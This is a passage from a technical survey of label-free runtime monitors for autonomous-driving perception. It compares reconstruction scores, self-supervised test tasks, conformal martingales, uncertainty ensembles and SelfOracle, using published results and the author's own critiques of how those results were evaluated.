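KITTI fits the reply better, because its PSNR is about 9 dB lower than in Frankfurt and Münster and its mIoU is 27 points lower. However, KITTI differs in its camera and image format as well as its streets. Changing the city within one collection barely affected the PSNR, so most of the 9 dB may come from how the images were recorded. The monitor also can't distinguish a different camera from noise. By the earlier formula, a clear KITTI image has the same PSNR as a Cityscapes image with noise of about 22 grey levels, which helps explain why the polynomial needed recalibrating.

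A PSNR threshold could therefore still warn of a noisy sensor or a very different camera. But the car would have no mIoU estimates for individual images above the threshold, and providing those estimates was the method's main advantage over DM.

### Better networks, worse predictions

Bär, Kusuma and Fingscheidt (2023), in *Improvements to Image Reconstruction-Based Performance Prediction for Semantic Segmentation*, tried three changes to the reconstruction decoder. They varied its starting parameters, shared some of its parameters with the segmentation decoder, and added connections to it from that decoder. These connections give the monitor access to later stages of the segmentation, where some errors arise. The best design reduced the prediction error, but the design with the highest correlation did not always predict mIoU best.

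Bär and colleagues also replaced the encoder. The table shows the lowest-error designs they report for SwiftNet in Lindau. The mIoU is for undisturbed images, and the other columns measure the prediction.

| Encoder | mIoU | Correlation | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 65.0% | 0.86 | 7.5 points |
| ResNet-50 | 65.2% | 0.89 | 6.9 points |
| Swin-T | 69.0% | 0.70 | 12.0 points |
| ConvNeXt-T | 74.8% | 0.68 | 12.6 points |

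The two encoders with the best segmentation had the least predictable accuracy. ConvNeXt-T also gave the worst predictions with DeepLabV3+, another segmentation design, where the average error was 13.1 points. This may be because some newer encoders resist random noise much better than they resist attacks. The same PSNR would then correspond to very different mIoUs, depending on the disturbance. Whatever the cause, a manufacturer that adopts a better segmentation network can't assume that the old monitor's error figures still apply.

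### Recognising a new domain

A monitor could use the same kind of decoder to recognise unfamiliar input without predicting mIoU. Sämann and Gross used one this way to separate simulated dawn streets from other conditions. They added a second decoder to a frozen DeepLabV3+ network, trained it on 2,392 dawn images and tested it on routes that were not in its training data.

The encoder's features contain a third as many numbers as the image. This is a far weaker bottleneck than in the autoencoder of Löhdefink and colleagues, but it did not prevent the separation. The simulator produced five images a second, so each 50-image average took ten seconds to collect. Among single dawn images, mIoU rose only slightly with PSNR, and Sämann and Gross concluded that PSNR alone was not enough to determine mIoU. But mIoU was far lower outside the training domain, so knowing whether the car had left that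 domain would still have been useful.

Hornauer, Holzbock and Belagiannis (2023) tested reconstruction on real images from another country in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Monocular Depth Estimation*. They froze two depth networks trained on KITTI and gave each a second decoder that rebuilt the image. They scored each image by taking the largest error among the three colour channels at each pixel and averaging over all pixels. This score separated 652 German test images from 300 images of Indian roads with an AUROC of 0.893 for one network and 0.960 for the other, while the best of four uncertainty measures reached 0.596 and 0.642. With the threshold set to accept 95% of the German images, 25% of the Indian images were also accepted with the first network and 15% with the second.

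Hornauer and colleagues also compared their decoder with separate autoencoders of the same design. The AUROC, averaged over Indian roads, simulated streets and photographs of rooms, was 0.960 and 0.977 with the frozen depth features and 0.522 and 0.350 with the autoencoders. The autoencoders reconstructed even the unfamiliar images well. According to the researchers, this is because an encoder trained to reconstruct learns general features that work for any image, whereas fixed depth features limit what the decoder can rebuild.

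This is the clearest evidence for using the monitored network's own features, though it doesn't show that every separate autoencoder would fail. Hornauer and colleagues' decoder receives features from several stages of the encoder, so an autoencoder of this design can pass fine detail through. Löhdefink and colleagues' autoencoder sent everything through a narrow bottleneck, and its PSNR did fall on American streets.

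Hornauer and colleagues found that the decoder reproduced the outlines of unfamiliar scenes but got the colours wrong, so the score may respond to a camera's colour settings or to the light as much as to a new country. With the first network, simulated driving scenes were easier to detect (AUROC 0.994) than Indian roads. The warning was justified for the simulated images, where the share of pixels with roughly the right depth was 51%, down from 91% on KITTI. Hornauer and colleagues did not report depth accuracy in India, so the experiment shows that the monitor detected the change there but not how much the change reduced accuracy.

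### Reconstructing features instead of pixels

A more recent approach avoids rebuilding the image altogether. *MaRS* (2026) describes an autoencoder that reconstructs the features of a frozen network. If Φ is the network, *z* = Φ(*x*) its features for an image *x*, and $\hat z$ the reconstruction, training minimises

$$L = \lVert z - \hat{z}\rVert_2^2$$

on familiar images only. The autoencoder learns to map features back towards those it saw in training, so unfamiliar ones should leave a larger residual *z* − $\hat z$. The method scores this residual with a Mahalanobis distance.

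If an autoencoder reconstructs the network's features instead of the image, no decoder has to invent details the network has discarded, such as the colour of a car. Javid and colleagues examine the internal features of their diffusion models for a related reason, because these may show responses that are weak or absent in the final image. But if a network gives an unfamiliar object the same features as a familiar one, an autoencoder that receives only those features will reconstruct them just as well.

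## Rotation prediction and other test tasks that need no labels

Copying an image is one task that a program can mark without labels. Another is identifying whether an image has been rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, which a network would get right a quarter of the time by guessing. *Unsupervised Representation Learning by Predicting Image Rotations* (2018) proposed this task for training networks on unlabelled images, on the grounds that recognising the rotation requires some knowledge of the objects shown. If a network can't tell how a picture of a dog has been rotated, it may also have trouble recognising the dog.

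### From rotation accuracy to classification accuracy

Deng, Gould and Zheng (2021), in *What Does Rotation Prediction Tell Us about Classifier Accuracy*, used this test task to predict a classifier's accuracy in new domains. Their network had shared layers followed by two small outputs, one for the object's class and one for the rotation. Training minimised the sum of the two losses:

$$L = L_{\text{class}}(x) + \frac{1}{4}\sum_{r} L_{\text{rot}}\bigl(R_r(x),\, r\bigr)$$

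where $R_r(x)$ is the image *x* rotated by *r* degrees. The extra task did not harm the classifier. On CIFAR-10, the small photographs of animals and vehicles, one network scored 94.75% with rotation training and 94.65% without it.

To learn how the two accuracies relate, the researchers needed many labelled test sets, so they made them by altering existing ones. They produced 500 versions of the CIFAR-10 test images and 500 versions of a set of 12 kinds of object cut out of COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. The alterations included noise, blur, simulated weather and changes of colour. They also put 1,000 different sets of backgrounds behind the handwritten digits of MNIST. None of this changes the right label, so each version yields one rotation accuracy and one classification accuracy. The correlation between them was 0.977 for CIFAR-10 and 0.883 for COCO. Deng and colleagues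 then fitted a straight line:

$$\hat a_{\text{class}} = w_1\,a_{\text{rot}} + w_0$$

For example, if $w_1$ were 1.5 and $w_0$ were −50 points, rotation accuracies of 90% and 80% would give predicted classification accuracies of 85% and 70%.

They tested the fitted lines on six real collections that had played no part in the fitting.

| Classifier trained on | Tested on | True accuracy | Predicted accuracy |
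|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | SVHN (house numbers) | 23.1% | 24.8% |
| MNIST | USPS (handwritten digits) | 65.5% | 53.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | 88.2% | 91.9% |
| COCO | Caltech | 92.6% | 90.7% |
| COCO | Pascal | 86.4% | 89.3% |
| COCO | ImageNet | 87.8% | 91.0% |

The method's predictions clearly reflected the digit classifier's far lower accuracy on house numbers than on other handwritten digits. They were less informative about the last three collections. The true accuracies spanned 6.2 points and the predictions only 1.7, and the method predicted the highest accuracy for ImageNet when the classifier did best on Caltech. The root mean squared error was 2.7 points. Guessing the average of the three true accuracies for each collection would have given 2.6, although computing that average requires labels.

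The correlations on altered images may be high partly for the same reason as those of Bär and colleagues, whose reconstruction score mostly reflected how much noise they had added. In the CIFAR-10 and COCO experiments, 75 of the 500 versions were made by applying 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths each, and a strong corruption will tend to lower both accuracies.

### Matching altered copies of an image

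Contrastive learning gives another test task. A program makes an altered copy of an image, for example by cropping it and changing its colours, and the network has to pick out that copy from a batch of other images. Peng, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *CAME*, replaced rotation accuracy with accuracy on this task. They cite a theorem that links the two losses:

$$L_{\text{con}} - O(M^{-1/2}) \;\le\; L_{\text{class}} + \log\frac{M}{K} \;\le\; L_{\text{con}} + O(M^{-1/2})$$

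where *M* is the number of other images in the comparison and *K* the number of classes. With many comparison images, the contrastive loss nearly determines the classification loss. But the theorem is about a network that minimises the contrastive loss, and a network trained in one domain need not minimise it in another. The evidence for using it on new domains is therefore mainly experimental.

Two of the published predictions for the CIFAR-10 classifier imply a fitted line that predicts classification accuracy as about 0.732 times the contrastive accuracy plus 15.6 points. On a corrupted version of the test images, the contrastive accuracy was 80.6%, so the predicted classification accuracy is 0.732 × 80.6 + 15.6 = 74.6%. The true figure was 73.7%. Deriving the digit classifier's line from its published predictions in the same way gives a slope of 2.24, about three times as steep, so a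 developer has to fit a new line for every classifier.

Peng and colleagues report much smaller errors than rotation gave, such as 0.5 points instead of 3.7 on CIFAR-10.1, but the two methods monitored different classifiers. Their error also ranged from 0.5 to 2.9 points when they varied only the weight of the contrastive loss in training, and they reported the lowest. Choosing the best weight this way requires labels from the new domain.

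### Flagging heart scans from another scanner

*Self-supervised Out-of-distribution Detection for Cardiac CMR Segmentation* (Gonzalez and Mukhopadhyay, 2021) applied test tasks to segmentation. The networks outlined the blood-filled space of the heart's left ventricle in MRI scans. The scans came from different centres, with 75 patients scanned on Siemens machines, 75 on Philips and 45 on General Electric.

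The standard score is the Dice coefficient, which is twice the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by the sum of their sizes. A network trained on Philips scans, with contrastive learning as its second task, scored 0.87 on other Philips scans, 0.37 on Siemens scans and 0.14 on General Electric scans. Users could not have detected these drops from the network's confidence. In one example, networks trained on different makes of scanner had an average confidence of 0.99 for the same patient, whether the Dice score was 0.96 or 0.73.

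The researchers tried two test tasks. In the contrastive one, the network had to give similar features to a scan and an altered copy, and different features to two different scans. In the other, a standard edge-detection program marked the edges in each scan and a second decoder learned to reproduce them. They added the loss on the test task to a measure of uncertainty:

$$s(x) = \lambda L_{\text{task}}(x) + \frac{1}{V}\sum_{j=1}^{V}\sigma_j(x)$$

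Here *V* is the number of voxels (three-dimensional pixels), and $\sigma_j$ is how much the prediction for voxel *j* varies over 30 runs, each with some of the network's units randomly switched off. The researchers chose the weight λ using scans from a second make of scanner and tested the result on the third.

The table shows the percentage of scans from unfamiliar scanners that each score failed to flag, with the threshold set to accept 95% of the training scans.

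| Score | Trained on Siemens | Trained on Philips | Trained on General Electric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive loss | 61% | 60% | 91% |
| Uncertainty | 85% | 72% | 23% |
| Contrastive loss and uncertainty | 60% | 58% | 19% |
| Edge loss | 66% | 99% | 53% |
| Uncertainty, network with edge task | 81% | 33% | 28% |
| Edge loss and uncertainty | 63% | 81% | 25% |

With the contrastive task, the combination was at least slightly better than either part alone, because each part caught scans that the other missed. Measuring uncertainty by the disagreement among three separately trained networks lowered the combined figures to 49%, 17% and 5%.

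The edge task failed badly for the Philips network. The network segmented scans from the other two makes of scanner very poorly, with Dice scores of 0.36 and 0.09, but the edge loss stayed within its normal range for 99% of those scans. Adding the edge loss to the uncertainty made detection worse, although the 33% detection rate for uncertainty alone varied greatly between training runs.

A hospital that buys a new scanner is in a similar position to a manufacturer that changes a car's camera. In both cases the subject is the same, but the new images look different and have no labels. However, hearts resemble one another far more than streets do, and a hospital has time for 30 runs per scan. Edge detection could also be a poor test task in fog, because the edge-detection program would itself mark fewer edges, so the network could match its output while missing a pedestrian.

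### Why street scenes give the rotation away

Rotation prediction is too easy on street scenes. Xu, Xiao and López found in *Self-supervised Domain Adaptation for Computer Vision Tasks* (2019) that a network easily reached 100% accuracy on full Cityscapes images. The sky is at the top and the road at the bottom, so the network doesn't have to recognise any objects. Fog leaves that layout largely intact. If rotation accuracy stays at 100% while segmentation gets worse, the fitted line will keep predicting the same segmentation accuracy.

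Xu and colleagues made the task harder by rotating small crops. They used rotation in training, to help a network that had learned segmentation from a computer game adapt to real streets. Crops of 256 by 256 pixels raised its mIoU on Cityscapes from 35.0% to 41.2%, while crops half as wide raised it to only 38.6%. The choice of crop therefore matters for training, but these results don't show whether rotation accuracy on crops tracks mIoU across domains. A crop of plain asphalt or sky has no visible right way up, so a monitor would also need to account for changes in how many such crops appear in the camera's images.

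*Unsupervised Domain Adaptation through Self-Supervision* (Sun, Tzeng and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar shortcut with images of house numbers. Most of these images show parts of the neighbouring digits at the sides. The classifier has to use the digit in the centre, but the rotation output learned to use the edges of the image. Training on both tasks reduced accuracy on handwritten digits from 92.2% to 85.8%. In a street scene, a rotation output could also rely on the skyline, while the segmentation output has to find a child between parked cars.

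Sun and colleagues also point out that an image's rotation does not depend on its brightness, so a change from daylight to dusk need not affect the prediction. They count this as an advantage because they want the network to ignore such changes. For a monitor, it is an advantage only if the change does not affect segmentation either.

### Two tests on driving data from 2026

Masked prediction hides part of the input and has a network predict it. Pavuluri, Karkhanis and Mushtaque (2026), in *Asleep at the Wheel*, tried it on driving video, using V-JEPA 2, a general-purpose video model from Meta, without changing it. They hid half of the image patches in each pair of frames and trained a small network to predict the features *z* of the full frames from those of the masked ones. If $\hat z$ is the prediction, the score is

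$$s = 1 - \cos(\hat z, z)$$

averaged over the clip. The small network learned only from nuScenes, which comes from Boston and Singapore. Its score separated those clips from two other driving collections, Waymo and BDD100K, with an AUROC of 0.965. Comparing *z* directly with the features of the masked frames gave only 0.45, so the separation came from training on nuScenes.

The researchers had instead wanted to find clips worth a human reviewer's time, such as clips of reckless driving. Within nuScenes, the score was little better than chance at this. Its average precision, which is high when the right clips come first in the ranking, was 0.29, compared with 0.24 for a random order. A simple classifier trained with labels on the same features reached 0.50. The test set had only 83 clips, 20 of them worth reviewing.

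A score that distinguishes clips from a different collection is useful for estimating domain mismatch. But the collections differ in sensor, resolution and colour as well as place, and the experiment did not test whether any perception model performed worse on the clips with high scores.

In *Forecasting the Past*, De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis (2026) monitored a model that observes other road users for five seconds and predicts their movement over the next five. For the test task, they trained a second decoder to predict the later half of the observed movement from the earlier half, so the right answer is already available. They tested it on data with unfamiliar cities and with rain, sleet and snow.

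The loss on this task was almost useless for detecting the change, with an AUROC of 0.51. A masked autoencoder that filled in randomly hidden positions did no better, at 0.49. The researchers then used the size of the gradient of the forecasting loss, which measures how strongly the loss would respond to a small change in the decoder's internal features. This gave an AUROC of 0.71.

Two forecasts can have nearly the same loss but very different gradients. Suppose a forecaster predicts a position with standard deviation σ and is wrong by *e*. Leaving out a constant, its loss is $e^2/2\sigma^2 + \ln\sigma$, and the gradient with respect to the predicted position has size $e/\sigma^2$. With σ = 1 m and *e* = 1 m, the loss is 0.5 and the gradient is 1. With σ = 0.5 m and *e* = 0.77 m, the loss is almost the same, but the gradient is about 3 because the second forecast was overconfident, which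 can't be seen from the loss alone.

De Vita and colleagues also tested the score against actual failures in a driving simulator. One second before a collision at an intersection, it distinguished the coming crash from safe driving with an AUROC of 0.961, compared with 0.655 for the masked autoencoder. The score took about 3 milliseconds to compute. The direction of the signal is less dependable. When the researchers removed certain manoeuvres, such as left turns, from another training set, the unfamiliar movements often produced smaller gradients than familiar ones.

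### Checking that both tasks fail together

Predicting accuracy from a test task assumes that whatever makes the network worse at the test task also makes it worse at its main task, and by a predictable amount. Deng and colleagues suggest that this happens because both outputs use the same features, which suit a new domain less well. Peng and colleagues also assume that programmed alterations resemble the changes a network will encounter in the world. The first assumption can fail when images show new kinds of object, because a network may correctly predict that a kangaroo is upside down even if it has no class for kangaroos. Both groups suggest using a separate detector to remove such images first.

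An engineer could check some of this before a car goes on sale. If the network scores nearly 100% on the test task in every available condition, the task is too easy to be informative. The engineer could also cover the sky in the images and see which output becomes less accurate, to find out whether the two outputs depend on the same parts of the image.

A third check compares gradients. *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2019) studied networks that take a training step on the test task for each new image. For a small step of size η, the main loss changes from $\ell_m$ to approximately

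$$\ell_m - \eta\,\nabla\ell_m\cdot\nabla\ell_s$$

where $\ell_s$ is the loss on the test task. If the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, their product is positive and practising the test task also improves the main one. The paper proved this for smooth, convex models and found that the same quantity governed success in a deep network. An engineer could compute it on labelled images from several conditions. A negative value would be a warning, but a positive one would not prove that the two accuracies fall together.

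The most direct check is to leave out a whole condition. With ACDC's labelled images, an engineer could fit the line on fog, rain and snow, then compare its predicted mIoU at night with the true figure. The prediction should at least be closer to that figure than the average mIoU of the other three conditions is. Repeating this for each condition would show how wrong the line can be on real conditions it was not fitted to.

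## From a stream of scores to an alarm: tests in simulated driving

False alarms add up quickly when a monitor judges every frame. At 30 frames a second, a false alarm rate of 1% per frame means 1,080 false alarms an hour. Limiting them to one an hour would require a rate of about one in 100,000 frames.

One remedy is to raise an alarm only after several flagged frames in a row. This filtering helps, but less than it would if frames were independent, in which case three flags in a row at 1% each would occur about once every nine hours. Successive frames are nearly identical, so a billboard that triggers a false flag in one frame will probably trigger another in the next. *LSRE* (2025) tested a monitor for dangerous traffic situations on 30 minutes of normal driving in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The monitor wrongly flagged 8.29% of frames without a filter and 0.98% with one,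 which still amounts to about 35 seconds of false warnings per hour.

Waiting for consecutive flags before raising an alarm also means missing more mismatches. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) studied a monitor that checks whether a driving model's planned path matches its written reasoning. Requiring two consecutive flags increased the share of alarms that were correct from 58% to 88%, but reduced the share of mismatches caught from 88% to 60%.

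Recorded road data seldom includes crashes, which makes it hard to test whether an alarm comes before the car makes a mistake. Researchers therefore use closed-loop simulators, where each steering command changes the next camera image and small errors can build up into a crash.

### SelfOracle

Stocco and Calzana (2019) and two colleagues, in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested SelfOracle, a monitor for networks that steer by a front camera. An autoencoder learns to reconstruct images of normal driving, and its mean squared pixel error is the score. The researchers fitted a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for quantities that are never negative, to the errors from normal driving. If *F(x)* is the share of this distribution at or below *x*, the threshold for a chosen false alarm rate *q* is

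$$\theta = F^{-1}(1-q)$$

In the example, the fitted curve has a shape parameter of 15 and a rate parameter of 392, so the average error is 15/392 = 0.038. The threshold is then 0.056 for a false alarm rate of 5% and 0.065 for 1%. DM's limit is twice the validation score, which isn't tied to a false alarm rate.

SelfOracle compares the average of several recent errors with the threshold, so one odd frame is less likely to set off the alarm. An average varies less than a single error, so the actual false alarm rate can differ from the chosen rate.

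The tests used a simulator from the online-education company Udacity, with three tracks and three steering networks that drove at up to 30 mph. The researchers added rain, snow, fog and a day/night cycle, and also combined the cycle with each kind of weather. Each effect grew and faded over 60 seconds. A program recorded every collision and every departure from the road in 72 two-lap runs, some of them in normal conditions.

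The researchers then divided the recordings into windows of 30 frames, or about three seconds. They counted a failure as predicted only if the alarm came in the window ending 50 frames, or over four seconds, before the failure. The false alarm rates are per window, not per frame.

| Model | Chosen rate | Failures predicted | False alarms, altered conditions | False alarms, normal conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
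| Variational autoencoder | 5% | 77% | 11.9% | 4.6% |
| Variational autoencoder | 1% | 56% | 5.2% | 0.2% |
| Autoencoder with one hidden layer | 5% | 72% | 10.6% | 5.2% |
| Autoencoder with one hidden layer | 1% | 60% | 5.3% | 0.2% |
| LSTM | 5% | 10% | 0.7% | 0% |

The paper's introduction gives the 77% with a false alarm rate of 1% in normal driving, but the detailed results show 4.6% at that threshold. An hour has 1,200 three-second windows, so 4.6% is about 55 false alarms an hour, and 0.2% is two or three. The stricter threshold is much closer to what a driver would tolerate, but it reduced the variational autoencoder's correct predictions from 405 to 294.

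The LSTM, a recurrent network that predicts the current frame from earlier ones, had an AUROC of 0.915, almost the same as the variational autoencoder's 0.924. But the threshold fitted to its errors was much too high for the altered conditions, and the LSTM predicted only a tenth of the failures.

SelfOracle's performance hardly declined when the researchers asked for warnings six seconds ahead. They advise caution about this result because the bad weather built up gradually and the images were unusual long before the car failed. A detector that only recognised heavy rain would also have given several seconds' warning of any crash in heavy rain, but it would have given the same warning when the car drove through safely. This may explain why 1,027 of the variational autoencoder's 1,432 alarms in altered conditions were false at the looser threshold.

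### Accumulating evidence with a martingale

Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, used a different way to combine scores. They set aside some familiar images for calibration and stored their scores $a_1, \dots, a_n$. The p-value of a new score *a* is the share of calibration scores that are at least as high:

$$p = \frac{|\{i : a_i \ge a\}|}{n}$$

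If 20 of 2,000 calibration images score at least as high as the new frame, p = 0.01. Familiar frames should give p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, whereas unfamiliar frames should give many small ones. The power martingale turns each p-value into a factor and multiplies the factors together:

$$M_t = \prod_{i=1}^{t} \epsilon\, p_i^{\,\epsilon-1}, \qquad 0 < \epsilon < 1$$

With ε = 0.5, p = 0.01 gives a factor of 5 and p = 0.5 gives 0.71. Any p-value below 0.25 raises the product. Suppose rain begins at the fourth frame:

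| Frame | p-value | Factor | Product *M* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.91 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 2.24 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 5.00 | 4.03 |
| 6 | 0.01 | 5.00 | 20.2 |
| 7 | 0.01 | 5.00 | 100.9 |

*Retrain or not retrain* (2021) describes a martingale of this kind as a gamble against the p-values being evenly spread. The gambler starts with 1 and stakes everything on each frame. The bet is fair because the factor averages exactly 1 when the p-values are evenly spread, so a large fortune is evidence that they aren't. Ville's inequality, which *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) uses to set alarm thresholds, makes this precise:

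$$P\left(M_t \ge \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\ \text{for some } t\right) \le \alpha$$

If the alarm sounds when *M* reaches 100, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the drive. A detector with a 1% false-alarm rate per frame would raise over a thousand false alarms in the first hour.

The trade-off for this guarantee is slow detection after a long familiar stretch, because the product *M* tends to shrink on familiar frames. With ε = 0.5, the logarithm of the factor averages ln 0.5 + 0.5 = −0.19 on these frames, so a minute of familiar driving at 30 frames a second multiplies *M* by about $10^{-151}$. Even if every later frame had a p-value of 0.01, *M* would then take about seven seconds to reach 100, or about seven minutes after an hour of familiar driving.

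Cai and Koutsoukos avoid this delay by multiplying only a few p-values at a time, usually 5 to 20. They also average the product over all values of ε from 0 to 1, so nobody has to choose one. But each new product is another chance for a false alarm, so a threshold of 100 no longer limits the risk to 1% over the whole drive.

### Why video frames are not exchangeable

The guarantee also requires exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the data is equally probable, as with a shuffled pack of cards. For any reordering π,

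$$P(z_1,\dots,z_N) = P(z_{\pi(1)},\dots,z_{\pi(N)})$$

Video does not meet this condition because neighbouring frames resemble each other. If an unusual road sign gives p = 0.01 in each of ten frames, *M* grows by a factor of $5^{10}$, or nearly ten million, although only one unusual object has appeared. This happened on a smaller scale in one of Cai and Koutsoukos's runs. Their autoencoder reconstructed a speed limit sign badly, and the p-values stayed low until the car had passed it.

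The first of two methods they tried takes several random samples from a variational autoencoder's encoding of one frame, decodes each, and computes a p-value from each reconstruction error. They treat the samples as exchangeable, but all of them come from the same frame, so an unusual road sign can lower all their p-values together. They then keep a running total, which never falls below zero, by adding the logarithm of *M* and subtracting a fixed allowance at each frame.

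The second method uses a network trained to map familiar images close to a central point, and scores each frame by its distance from that point. It multiplies the p-values of the most recent frames. Cai and Koutsoukos acknowledge that these p-values may not be independent, but argue that over a short window the frames differ mainly by random noise.

Their results suggest that frames are not exchangeable even within short windows. With 20-frame windows and an alarm when the logarithm of *M* exceeded 16, one of 108 familiar runs raised a false alarm. A logarithm of 16 corresponds to an *M* of about 8.9 million, so if frames were exchangeable, each window would have had at most a one in 8.9 million chance of exceeding it. If every run also lasted about 140 frames, as one example did, the chance of any false alarm across the 108 runs would have been under 0.2%.

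*CODiT* (Kaur, 2022) takes the order of frames into account. Its score measures whether a network's response to a time series still changes as expected when its timing changes. This can reveal unusual motion, such as a car drifting sideways, even if each frame looks normal.

### Emergency braking in simulated rain

Cai and Koutsoukos tested both detectors on emergency braking in CARLA. A car travelling at 90 to 100 km/h approached a stopped car about 100 metres ahead, and a network estimated the distance from camera images. The training images had a rain setting between 0 and 20 on a scale of 0 to 100. In 92 of 200 runs, the rain rose past 20 as the car approached. In one of those runs, the error in the estimated distance grew from about half a metre to almost 11 metres and the car crashed.

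The detectors caught the rain in all 92 runs and raised between zero and two false alarms in the other 108, depending on the settings. The average delay was 12 to 21 frames, or 0.6 to 1 second. At 97 km/h, a car covers up to 27 metres in that time. The researchers measured the delay from when the rain setting passed 20, so it doesn't show how much time remained before a crash. They chose the alarm thresholds by searching for settings with a short enough delay, so the low false alarm rate is an experimental result without a mathematical guarantee.

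In a second test, black lines painted on the road misled a network that drove the car. The detectors flagged all 105 runs with painted lines, but only 69 of those runs ended in a crash. In the other 36, the detectors correctly identified the road as unusual, but the alarm was false as a prediction of a crash.

The detector that measures distance from a central point takes about 2 milliseconds per frame, while the variational autoencoder takes 37 milliseconds with 10 samples and 75 with 20. The braking system receives a frame every 50 milliseconds, so the autoencoder can't keep up when it draws 20 samples on the computer used in the tests.

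### Comparison with uncertainty

*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) compared SelfOracle with two measures of uncertainty in the Udacity simulator. The first uses a deep ensemble, which is several copies of the steering network, each trained from a different random start, and measures uncertainty as the variance of their steering angles. The second uses Monte Carlo dropout, which reruns one network with random units switched off, as in the heart-scan experiments.

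The 265 failures came from extreme weather and lighting, milder weather, and faulty steering networks driving in sunshine. The table shows the share of failures predicted, followed in brackets by the share of alarms that were correct. Each figure is an average over warnings one, two and three seconds before failure.

| Cause of failure | SelfOracle | Dropout, 32 runs | Ensemble of 10 | Ensemble of 50 |
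|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme weather and lighting | 95% (72%) | 96% (22%) | 100% (42%) | 100% (100%) |
| Milder weather | 84% (44%) | 83% (26%) | 92% (96%) | 90% (91%) |
| Faulty networks in sunshine | 57% (65%) | 95% (63%) | 95% (100%) | 93% (98%) |

The ensembles did best overall. SelfOracle did well in extreme weather, where it raised fewer false alarms than the ensemble of ten. It did worst with the faulty networks, as expected for a monitor that uses only the image, because sunshine on a familiar track looks normal whichever network is steering. It still caught 57% of these failures, perhaps because the camera shows the road from an unusual angle when the car strays from its lane.

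The ensembles also gave earlier warnings. The ensemble of ten predicted 100% of failures one second ahead and 88% three seconds ahead, compared with 94% and 64% for SelfOracle. An ensemble of five needed 2.5 milliseconds per image, while SelfOracle needed 12.8. But these steering networks are tiny, and running five copies of a modern driving model with billions of parameters would be much harder.

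The ensembles' results warrant caution for two reasons. First, the researchers reported each method's results at the threshold where it performed best, which a manufacturer could not know in advance. Second, they used recordings of failures from earlier simulations, but trained the ensemble's networks afresh and kept only those that drove well. When a faulty network had produced the recording, the ensemble therefore seems to have measured how much sound networks disagreed about the same images, not how uncertain the faulty network was.

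Recent evidence also supports dropout as a measure of risk. *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (2026) sorted 113,000 simulated episodes into tenths by dropout uncertainty. The failure rate rose from 1.01% in the least uncertain tenth to 14.96% in the most uncertain. After a simple conversion from uncertainty to failure probability, the predictions had a calibration error of only 0.014 on new maps. But an alarm for every episode in the most uncertain tenth would still be false about 85% of the time.

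SelfOracle did poorly when Yu and colleagues retested it on a modern driving model, Nvidia's Alpamayo 1.5. They trained its autoencoders on 125,969 images and set the false alarm rate to 5%. The simple autoencoder flagged three of nine unsafe plans and 16 of 91 safe ones. The variational autoencoder flagged none of the unsafe plans and three of the safe ones. Their own best monitor, which compared the model's written reasoning with its planned path, flagged seven unsafe plans and 18 safe ones. Nine unsafe plans are too few to estimate rates precisely, and the test used a version of SelfOracle adapted to a new simulator.

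*InFeR* (2025) found that reconstruction-based monitors on robots that navigate by camera struggled to detect blocked paths with few visual features. This is probably because plain surfaces are easy to reconstruct.

Novelty and failure can also be unrelated in real recordings. Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, tested a driving model on nuScenes. They counted a frame as a failure if the planned path averaged more than two metres from the human driver's, or if it led to a collision that the driver had avoided. The novelty of the model's front-camera features predicted these failures no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.500. A monitor trained on labelled failures reached 0.900 using only the car's motion, the driving command and the planned path. The training and test frames came from the same collection, so this result concerns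 failures within a familiar domain, and novelty could still reveal a change of country.

### Whether the warning leaves time to act

Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *SRP*, measured warning times for three driving models in CARLA. They trained a monitor on the models' internal features, using recorded collisions, traffic violations and departures from the route as labels. They compared it with temporal consistency, a label-free measure of how much a model's plans and controls change from one moment to the next. For both methods, they counted only warnings in the last two seconds before a failure and set thresholds that allowed false alarms on up to 5% of safe frames.

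| Driving model | Trained monitor: failures predicted | Average warning | Temporal consistency: failures predicted | Average warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveTransformer | 50% | 0.70 s | 51% | 0.63 s |
| UniAD | 73% | 1.12 s | 57% | 0.77 s |
| VAD | 71% | 1.23 s | 72% | 1.16 s |

The averages include missed failures as zero seconds of warning. For the failures it did predict, the trained monitor gave 1.4 to 1.7 seconds' warning. That may be enough for automatic braking in a city, but probably not for a distracted driver to take over. A 5% false alarm rate means three minutes of false warnings in every hour of safe driving.

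Liang and colleagues chose these thresholds on the test routes. When they fixed the thresholds on other routes beforehand, temporal consistency predicted 60% of failures on DriveTransformer, compared with 44% for the trained monitor. The comparison included no reconstruction monitor, so it doesn't show how much warning such a monitor would give.

In other settings, a threshold can miss its target false-alarm rate by even more. In tests of robot control models, *RESCUE* (2026) set a threshold for 5% false alarms on validation data, but the actual rate was 26.5%, even though the monitor ranked failures well. Another monitor, which tracked how long the robot had gone without making progress, raised the alarm too late to save much time by stopping the robot.

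The most direct way to test an alarm is to act on it. *Dual Stress* (2026) reran 85 scenarios that had ended in collisions in a physics simulator, braking fully from the moment of the alarm, and avoided 82 of the collisions. The alarm came from a navigation controller, not from a domain mismatch score. The experiment also had no comparison runs that braked at moments without an alarm, and full braking might have prevented many of these collisions whenever it began. Repeating the experiment with SelfOracle or a martingale would show whether their alarms come early enough to be useful.

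### What a simulator leaves out

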